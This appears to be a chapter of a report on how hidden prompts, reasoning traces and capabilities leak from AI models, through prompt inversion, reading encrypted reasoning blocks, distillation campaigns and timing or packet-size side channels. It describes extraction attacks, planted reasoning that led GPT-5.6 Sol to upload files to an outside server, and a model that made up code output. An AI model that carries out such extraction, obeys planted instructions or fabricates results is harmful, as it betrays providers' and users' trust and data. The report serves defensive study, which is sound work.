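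They then trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities for a single token. It learned from about two million prompts and the probabilities that Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, produced after each one. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word.

Researchers usually score partial recovery with token F1, which measures how many tokens the guess and the real prompt share:

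F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in the guess + tokens in the prompt)

Suppose the army's instructions in the bridge example are "Answer briefly and never mention the river", and count each word as a token. The guess "Answer briefly and always mention the river" has an F1 of 86%, although it reverses the instruction about the river. The guess "Keep replies short and say nothing about the river" has the right meaning but an F1 of only 38%.

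*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* did better by using the probabilities at many positions in the answer. A model often echoes its prompt as it writes, so later positions can reveal words that the first one doesn't. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" from the prompt only after the model had written "fear". Because the last layer is redundant, the method needs only about 4,600 scores per position for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, instead of about 100,000.

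This inverter recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, and 60% of a separate set of coding prompts. It recovered only 13% of a set of more conversational prompts, and a similar inverter for the newer Llama 3 Instruct never recovered more than 33%.

System prompts were much harder to recover. Token F1 was 38% on one collection and 34% on another, rising to 51% and 44% after the inverter had trained on 50 examples from each. The researchers think the scores were low because developers train chatbots not to reveal their system prompts. The attack also relies on logit bias to collect the scores it uses as input, and most commercial providers have withdrawn that feature.

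### Inferring a prompt from ordinary answers

An adversary who sees only text can make up for some of the missing information by collecting more answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, ran each hidden prompt 64 times and gave all the answers to an inverter. The results for Llama 2 Chat on prompts from the same large collection show how much the kind of access matters:

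| Study | What the inverter used | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Sampled text | 0% | 65% |
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities at one position | 23% | 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 answers | 21% | 80% |
| *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* | Probabilities at 64 positions | 51% | 89% |

To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues sent a chatbot four harmless requests, such as asking for 16 short sentences describing itself. The answers gave the inverter 64 lines of text. These requests don't look like attempts to extract the prompt, so a filter for such attempts would be unlikely to block them.

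Token F1 was 74% on system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written, which resembled the inverter's training examples. It was 38% on 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customized chatbots. Still, GPT-4o rated 19 of the 29 recovered prompts as likely to produce outputs similar to the originals'. That level of accuracy might be enough to clone a chatbot, but it wouldn't be enough to reliably recover a password or a list of customers from the prompt.

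An answer also can't reveal an instruction that had no effect on it. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and as a technology forecaster after that. An adversary who never types the word will see only the historian's answers.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, claim to recover a prompt from a single answer. Their inverter works backward from the end of the answer, predicting the previous token at each step. On 100 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the inverter's token F1 was 64%, compared with 21% for the best version they tested of the 64-answer method.

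They also report recovering 65% of the prompts exactly. That can't be right under the usual definition, because an exact recovery has an F1 of 100%, so the average F1 would have to be at least 65%. On answers from Llama 2, F1 was only 12%. Someone should repeat the experiment on larger models before anyone relies on it.

Adversaries sometimes have the model's weights but not the prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes this access, and points out that Qwen and DeepSeek publish weights and also run public web services. An adversary with the same model could test a guessed prompt by calculating how probable that prompt makes the answers they have seen, much as Amram did with descriptions of owl lovers.

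Many adversaries try to make the model recite its prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) surveys methods that range from handwritten requests to an attacking agent trained by reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues tried 20 handwritten requests on Llama 2 Chat after instructing it not to reveal the prompt. None recovered a prompt exactly, and the best averaged a token F1 of 33%.

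*Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system prompts from leading commercial models, but it measured success by whether repeated attempts produced consistent text. A model could make up a similar, plausible prompt each time. Even a genuine prompt shows only that the model will disclose its instructions when asked. The model's ordinary answers may reveal very little about those instructions.

### Inferring reasoning from the answer

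Similarly, an adversary might infer hidden reasoning from an ordinary answer, get the model to write it out again, or read a stored copy through a flaw in the interface. Only the first would show that the answer itself reveals the reasoning.

Some answers reveal nothing about the reasoning behind them. Panfilov and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose an obscure chemistry topic, work through it privately and reply only "Ready". The hidden trace they recovered discussed a reaction mechanism in detail, but nobody could work out the topic from "Ready".

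A worked answer reveals more about a model's method than the final result alone. In one math problem, **a** is (1, 2), **b** is (−3, 2), and the task is to find k such that k**a** + **b** is parallel to **a** − 3**b**. A model could write out the coordinates and solve an equation, or notice that k/1 must equal 1/(−3). Both methods give k = −1/3, so the number doesn't show which one the model used. GPT-5.4 mini's visible answer worked through the coordinates, which makes that method more likely, although the model may have tried others first in its hidden reasoning.

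*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tests whether an inverter can reconstruct a whole reasoning trace. The researchers had a weak open model solve 10,000 problems, then trained the inverter to produce each of the model's traces from the question and answer. They then gave the inverter questions along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. DeepSeek-R1 is a stronger model that shows its reasoning, so they could compare the reconstructed traces with the real ones.

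The trained inverter reached a token F1 of 49%, compared with 38% for the same model before training. Part of the gain may come from length, since the real traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, the trained inverter's 5,400 and the untrained model's 1,000. Adding a summary of the reasoning to the trained inverter's input raised its F1 to 53%.

These figures don't show how much the answer contributed. Any two attempts at a problem will share its numbers and technical terms, and the comparison doesn't include an inverter that saw only the question. Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted traces that would help train a student model, which didn't need to match the original reasoning.

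### Getting a model to restate its reasoning

A model that won't reveal its reasoning when asked may still do so if the prompt contains examples whose visible answers include reasoning. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, using open-weight models so they could record the hidden traces and compare them with the models' visible answers.

For each question, they recorded the model's hidden trace under an ordinary prompt and its hidden trace under the special prompt. They compared the visible reasoning with both, using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed:

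| Model | Overlap with the hidden trace under the same prompt | Overlap with the hidden trace under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.19 | 0.09 |

When the researchers simply asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning, the two scores were 0.14 and 0.17. The special prompt therefore got the model to disclose much more of its hidden reasoning.

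It disclosed much less of what it would have written for an ordinary customer. Qwen3-14B's hidden traces with and without the special prompt overlapped by only 0.34, so either the prompt changed the reasoning or the reasoning varies that much between runs. With Qwen3.6-27B, an adversary would get a fairly close copy of the trace written under the special prompt, but that trace had little in common with the usual one.

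Lu and colleagues didn't try the method on commercial models, because the main providers' terms restrict this kind of extraction. An adversary who did try it wouldn't have the hidden trace to compare with the output, so they couldn't tell whether the model had restated its reasoning or made up a new explanation.

### Reading stored reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues found a way to read the encrypted blocks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent to customers. The providers had not tied each block to the conversation that produced it, so their systems would accept it in a different conversation, from a different customer and often with a different model from the same company. However, Anthropic's other models did not use blocks from Claude Fable 5.

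The researchers used this flaw to obtain readable traces from models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had a model transcribe the contents and didn't break the encryption. The transcribed text could contain errors, and they had no original traces to check it against.

The researchers instead compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported for billing. On 120 programming problems, the two were close in most cases. This makes large omissions unlikely, but it doesn't show that the recovered wording is accurate.

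The researchers also recovered text from 315,320 blocks in logs that people had posted online, and found passwords, API keys and personal information. Of 704 private details from real users' sessions, 640 also appeared at least partly in the visible conversation. This is further evidence that the recovered text is real, because a model inventing it could hardly have matched so many details. The other 64 may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions, or from passages that users had deleted before posting the logs, not realizing that the encrypted blocks still held them.

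A researcher named Green had already reported the blocks' portability to the providers in May 2026, but according to Green they didn't acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues tested their attack in early July and warned the providers before publishing in August. All three providers acknowledged the report, after which the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This doesn't establish that every service built on these models is safe.

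Physical security at the data center would not have prevented this, because the providers were sending the traces out of the building. A provider could keep the traces on its own servers and give the customer only a random reference number, though this would require more storage. It could also keep sending encrypted blocks but reject any returned by a different user or in a different conversation.

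### Whether a trace describes the computation

Even a perfectly copied trace records only what the model wrote. The model uses all its layers to compute each token, and the trace may omit what determined the result. If the officer's question about the bridge includes a colleague's guess that it is unsafe, the guess might make the model more likely to answer "no" even though the trace covers only the steel.

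Lu and colleagues cite two studies that found this kind of omission. In a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, language models justified biased answers without mentioning what had biased them. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that leading reasoning models often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers. Other researchers altered the written reasoning and found that the final answer didn't always change as it should have if the model had been relying on that reasoning. Most of this evidence predates the models whose traces Panfilov and colleagues recovered, and newer models may leave out more or less of what influences their answers. The 2026 study of language models playing chess found a similar gap between their written reasoning and their moves.

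A model's reasoning trace does affect its answer, however, because the model reads the trace as it writes. Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi K3, a model from another company, the first sentence of Opus 4.8's reasoning about a physics problem. Kimi's visible answer then began almost exactly as Opus's had, with the same heading. Without that sentence, it began differently. In another test, they planted reasoning that contained an instruction to upload files to an outside server, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction while writing a script for an unrelated request.

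A recovered trace can therefore show some of what led to an answer, but it may leave out something important. It may also be hard to read. GPT-5's trace about the chemistry topic began "We need need comply, internal reasoning maybe pick topic", and Panfilov and colleagues found garbled passages like this more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. A reader can guess what such passages mean, but the model may not be using a clipped phrase in its ordinary sense.

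## Copying a model's abilities from its answers: experiments and reported campaigns

A model's ordinary answers can give a rival good enough examples to distill a model that solves the same problems. The rival doesn't need to know whether a reasoning trace fully and accurately shows how the original model reached its answer.

### Questions, answers, filtering and training

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical case. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

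The last step is the same next-token training that language models go through in pre-training, with the teacher's answers as the text. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the quantity that training reduces as

L = − Σᵢ Σₜ log P(rᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, rᵢ,₁ … rᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here qᵢ is a question, rᵢ,ₜ is token t of the teacher's answer to it, and P is the probability the student gives that token after reading the question and the answer so far. If the teacher wrote "closed" and the student gives that token a probability of 50%, it adds 0.69 to the total. At 84%, it adds 0.17.

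How much a student model learns depends heavily on the choice of questions. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a student with half a billion weights, on answers to several sets of math questions. Its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, started at 35.6%. Answers to medium-difficulty questions raised it to 45.1%, and answers to somewhat harder ones raised it to 47.4%. But answers to s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions from 2025, left it almost unchanged, at 35.0%. The s1K answers did help a student with 7 billion weights, raising its average on three math tests from 70.0% to 79.6%, almost as much as answers to the usual questions did.

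Javaheri and colleagues filtered the teacher's answers: they had the teacher answer each question eight times and kept one correct answer. Filtering raised the average scores of the smallest and largest students by less than a point. A middle-sized student scored 42.9% with filtered answers and 61.1% without, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

A better teacher doesn't always help either. The student with 7 billion weights scored 80.1% after training on answers from an older Qwen model, but only 54.4%, below its starting score, after training on answers from the newer Qwen3-14B. One possible reason is that newer reasoning models write long answers, and the tests cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens.

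So the student's builder must already have a pre-trained model, chips to train it on, suitable questions and a way to check answers. The pre-trained model also has to be good enough. Javaheri and colleagues tried to extend one of their experiments to two other small models, Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, and concluded that these were too weak for it.

### Copying style and copying skill

A student model can copy a teacher model's tone and layout without gaining its skill. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 copied its style more than its abilities. Training on reasoning traces gave better results in 2025, at least in math, because traces include the intermediate steps. Javaheri and colleagues tested a model with 32 billion weights that had trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 91.4% on three math tests, compared with 93.6% for a model of the same size that had learned by practicing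 on problems instead of imitating a teacher.

Most leading American AI developers hide their models' reasoning traces. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, tried to get the benefit of traces from final answers alone. They collected real traces from four open model families. For each question and final answer, they paired the real trace with invented traces that led to the same answer, and trained a model with 4 billion weights to prefer the real one. This model could write a plausible trace for any question and answer, including answers from models that were not in its training data.

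They used the invented traces to train a student with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 examples. These are the results when the answers came from DeepSeek:

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Traces from an inverter like Zhang and colleagues' | 28.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek's real traces | 49.3% | 23.0% |
| Traces from Shen and colleagues' model | 57.9% | 33.2% |

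The student scored 51.6% and 28.4% after training on only 1,250 examples. GPT-5.6-Luna is a commercial model whose traces are hidden. Training the student on its visible answers plus invented traces raised the scores by 8.9 and 6.4 points over training on the answers alone.

The student did better with the invented traces than with the real ones, so its score can't measure how accurately the invented traces reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning. Shen and colleagues tested that accuracy separately. A judge model compared two invented traces for the same problem, one based on the original model's answer and one based on another model's. It picked the first as closer to the real trace 57% to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A second judge model did so 55% to 58% of the time. A final answer therefore carries a faint sign of how the model that wrote it tends to reason.

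Some of the gain may come from the model that wrote the traces rather than from DeepSeek. It is larger than the student and can do math itself, and the main comparisons don't include a student trained on that model's own solutions. Each score also comes from a single training run.

The results on other subjects show that a test score can easily mix skill with the way answers are presented. Before training, the student scored 0.2% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing among the four options would give 25%, presumably because it didn't state its choices in a form that could be scored. Training on math traces raised its score to 50.3%, and some of that rise must come from learning to present an answer. On GPQA, a graduate-level test with four options, its score rose from 3.5% to 19.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

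### Practice after imitation

A company that had gone to the trouble of collecting a rival's answers would probably train its model further afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues compared this with imitation, using the same questions for both. The figures are averages over three math tests:

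| Student | No training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

Doing both worked best for every student model, though imitation added about a point or less for the Qwen models and more than six points for Gemma and Llama.

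Imitation helps because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A student with a 1% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 72% of the time, which gives training a success to reinforce. Javaheri and colleagues found that imitation raised the share of problems a student could solve in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to help it solve them on the first attempt.

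Imitation can also remove a bad habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for math, often answered problems by writing code and making up its output. Practice reinforced this habit because the made-up output was often right. Imitating the teacher's answers, which contained no code, removed the habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only student in the comparison that learned more from imitation than from practice.

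### Making answers harder to learn from

Several defenses try to make a teacher's answers worse training material while keeping them useful to customers. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the program picks each token. It uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens would most harm a model trained on them, then makes those tokens more likely by an adjustable amount.

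The paid customer reads the same altered answers, so the teacher gets worse too. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, the low, mild and high settings cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. They measured two students straight after imitation and again after reinforcement learning:

| Answers the student imitated | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before practice | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after practice | Llama-3.2-3B, before practice | Llama-3.2-3B, after practice |
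|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High setting | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

For the Qwen student, the damage from the low and mild settings disappears after practice. This result partly supports the paper's title, but it is weak evidence. After practice, the student that had imitated unaltered answers was only 0.3 points ahead of the one that had imitated nothing, so the defense had almost no advantage to remove. Nearly the same treatment gave 41.6% in the earlier comparison, so differences of under a point could easily be chance.

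The defense worked against the Llama student, which had more to gain from the teacher. After practice, the students that had imitated altered answers did worse than if they had never imitated the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can sometimes work, though they suspect that the students simply had a worse teacher. They also object that few providers would accept a 10% loss of accuracy for their customers, which seems right in either case.

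Ma and colleagues try to avoid that drawback by having a second language model rewrite each reasoning trace. The rewrite must keep the final answer correct and the text sensible while making the steps less useful for training. An optimizing program generates many versions of the rewriting instruction, tests each by training stand-in students on the rewritten traces, and uses the scores to generate better ones. Ma and colleagues report that this cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for stronger students, while leaving the teacher as accurate as before or better. But they define success by the student's performance after imitation, and practice might still restore what the student lost.

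The same rewriting can plant a watermark, an association between a trigger and a response that a student model will learn. The provider can later test a suspect model for the watermark. This would help prove that copying happened, but wouldn't stop it.

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether a rival could work around the summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show in place of full traces. They gave summaries of a Qwen model's reasoning to a small, ordinary Llama model and asked it to write out the full working. They then trained a Llama student on the result, followed by reinforcement learning:

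| What the student imitated before practice | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

On the two harder tests, training on the rebuilt traces worked about as well as training on the full ones. On the easier GSM8K, it left the student worse than no imitation, although a second round of training made up the loss. Training on the summaries alone gave no lasting benefit. Traces that the small Llama model wrote without seeing the summaries gave none either, so the useful information came from the teacher.

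Javaheri and colleagues got a similar result with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they obtained the full traces through a variant of Panfilov and colleagues' attack, which still worked through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Students trained on the full traces averaged 29.1% and 28.8% after practice, slightly below the 30.5% achieved with the open Qwen teacher. A student this small therefore seems unable to use what a stronger commercial model adds.

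These results all come from one student model with 3 billion weights, working on math. When the student was a Qwen2.5 model, it did equally well after practice whether it had imitated full traces, rebuilt traces or no traces. The experiments give good reason not to judge a defense until the rival has finished training, but they are weaker evidence that summaries fail to protect a leading model.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that full reasoning traces have become harder to extract. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Rivals can still collect the answers and summaries, which OpenAI can't withhold without removing part of what customers pay for.

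### The campaigns that companies reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, divided very unevenly:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence particular to that company |
|---|---|---|---|
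| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and reworded answers to politically sensitive questions | Synchronized accounts with shared payment methods, traced to particular researchers |

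Anthropic also cites IP addresses, infrastructure details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It expresses high confidence in all three attributions. Outsiders can't check them because the underlying records aren't public.

Claude isn't for sale in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

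DeepSeek sent the fewest requests, but some were well chosen. Some had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces reasoning traces for training without access to Claude's hidden reasoning. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A student model can be trained on its own attempts, with such grades as the reward. Like Stockfish's scores for moves it didn't play, the grades also provide information about answers the teacher would never have given.

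OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Lawfare, another policy publication, reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. That is less than 1% of the number Anthropic attributes to MiniMax.

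### Government accusations and the Chinese response

The US government took up the accusation on April 23 in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, which blamed mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The passage of the memo that Lawfare quotes describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and prompts designed to get past the models' restrictions. Neither requires breaking into American networks, although Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says the actors did so. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

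In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

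The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which data went into which model, though it doesn't show that the campaign never happened.

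The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. They were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Documents in the Reuters review show Beijing encouraging distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, without instructing companies to distill American models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions in July. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was warning of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI companies.

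DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation in early 2025, after R1's success. Javaheri and colleagues note that the accusation was rebutted later that year and resurfaced in 2026. For the rebuttal, they cite the R1 team's own paper in *Nature*, among other sources.

### How much the copying was worth

Anthropic supports export controls on chips and defends them by arguing that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

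According to the Washington Examiner's summary of the White House memo, foreign developers can't use distillation to replicate the full capabilities of American models, but they can use it to sell something similar for less. In an article by ASIS, an association of security professionals, a commentator named Qian says such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

The number of exchanges isn't enough to determine how much the collected answers helped. In the experiments above, a few thousand examples were enough to change a small model's math scores, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could be valuable. But those small models started out weak, and a large model that already does well may gain much less from each example. Measuring the benefit would require training the same large model with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies could do.

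If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, all three campaigns together collected at most about 3.5% of the bits needed to determine a trillion 8-bit weights, so the answers couldn't have revealed all the weights of a model that size. At best, the people running the campaigns got examples of good work in coding and tool use, plus Claude's evaluations of other answers, and they still had to supply the training method.

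Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to refuse dangerous requests that the original would refuse. Shen and colleagues' results offer some support, since their small student models responded safely to only 16% to 22% of harmful requests, even after training on real traces. But the students were trained on math problems, so they had seen few refusals.

### Why guarding the weights didn't help

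None of these reports involves stolen weights. The servers sent answers to anyone with an account, as designed, so a more secure data center would have made no difference.

A provider can hinder copying by controlling who gets answers, how many they get, and to which questions. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, startups and security researchers, the types that resellers had exploited most. A limit on queries per account would do little on its own, because 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is only about 700 each, and a busy programmer could easily send that many.

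Monitoring has to connect the accounts instead, because a request to act as an expert data analyst becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The three agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. They also want companies to compare records, since a rival can spread its requests over several providers. Javaheri and colleagues agree that looking across many queries is more promising than altering each answer, but they think current systems mostly recognize a campaign after it has happened.

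The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would harm fewer customers than using antidistillation sampling for everyone, but any honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies say the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Refusing a whole subject can help prevent copying when few legitimate customers need that subject. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a September report from Anthropic that these safeguards frustrated a rival provider that wanted to copy the model's cyber skills. A company can't refuse all coding or math questions without losing much of its business.

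Account checks also don't control what happens to answers after customers receive them. Martindale reports that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, while purchases of other people's conversations remain much harder to catch. The seller may be a genuine customer who asked ordinary questions.

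## Measurements of side channels: timing, traffic and shared hardware

Someone without access to a user's conversations may still learn about them by measuring how the computer handles them. Every answer takes time and power to produce and travels over a network in packets whose size can be measured. In the bridge example, an eavesdropper who can measure the length of each word in the encrypted answer could tell "closed", with six letters, from "safe", with four.

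Side channels differ in how close the adversary has to be. Some attacks work from any ordinary account, while others require the adversary to have access to the network between the user and the service, run a program on the same processor, or place an instrument beside the machine.

### From an ordinary account

When a language model reads a prompt, the calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A service can therefore make replies start sooner by saving these calculations and reusing them for another prompt that starts the same way, which is called prompt caching. If customers share a cache, a reply that starts quickly suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

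*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of random letters, typically 5,000, and another then sent a prompt that began with the first 95% of it. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for completely new ones. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

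The timing also revealed part of a model's architecture. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. In some models of this kind, each token's calculations depend on the whole text, so saved work can't be reused for a text with a different ending. OpenAI's model responded faster even when only the beginning of a text matched an earlier one. Gu and colleagues took this as evidence that the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, which OpenAI had not made public.

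A provider can keep customers' caches separate only if it can tell the customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. But it found sharing at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own account. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the requests showed sharing. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so an adversary wouldn't need to time them. Customers who supplied their own provider credentials through OpenRouter were protected.

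In both studies, the researchers already knew the prompt they were looking for. Fahey warns that an adversary could reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token, but the experiment didn't include this. It is easier to check whether somebody has recently sent a particular document, because the adversary can copy its beginning exactly.

Response times can also show how the operator runs a model. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The system keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects, then resumes drafting from that point. Text that the small model can predict therefore appears faster.

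Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, looked for this in GPT-4 by timing easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version took equally long on both. A preview version in January 2024 was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast. OpenAI had evidently adopted some such method, though the timings don't show which one.

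### On the network path

Encryption hides the contents of a packet but usually not its length:

size of encrypted packet = size of text + constant

Chatbots often send each token in its own packet as soon as the model produces it. If a packet contains the token plus a constant 100 bytes, "closed" makes a packet of 107 bytes and "safe" makes one of 105, counting the space before each word. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network or at the user's internet provider could work out token lengths from packet sizes. They found the weakness in 11 of the 16 services they examined, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude.

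Many sentences share the same pattern of lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun in the first blank and a five-letter noun in the second. They count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are about 796,000 ways to fill the blanks.

To choose between such possibilities, they trained a language model to turn lengths into sentences. It used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next and learned phrases the chatbot often used from sample answers. The method accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, responded by adding a string of random length to each token it sent.

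An eavesdropper may care only about the topic of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 phrasings 100 times each, along with roughly 11,700 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets and trained classifiers on them to pick out the conversations about money laundering. They held out 20 of the phrasings for testing.

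Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that were on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flagged, and a perfect score is 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Money laundering came up in nearly half of these conversations, but it would be rare in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could flag 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

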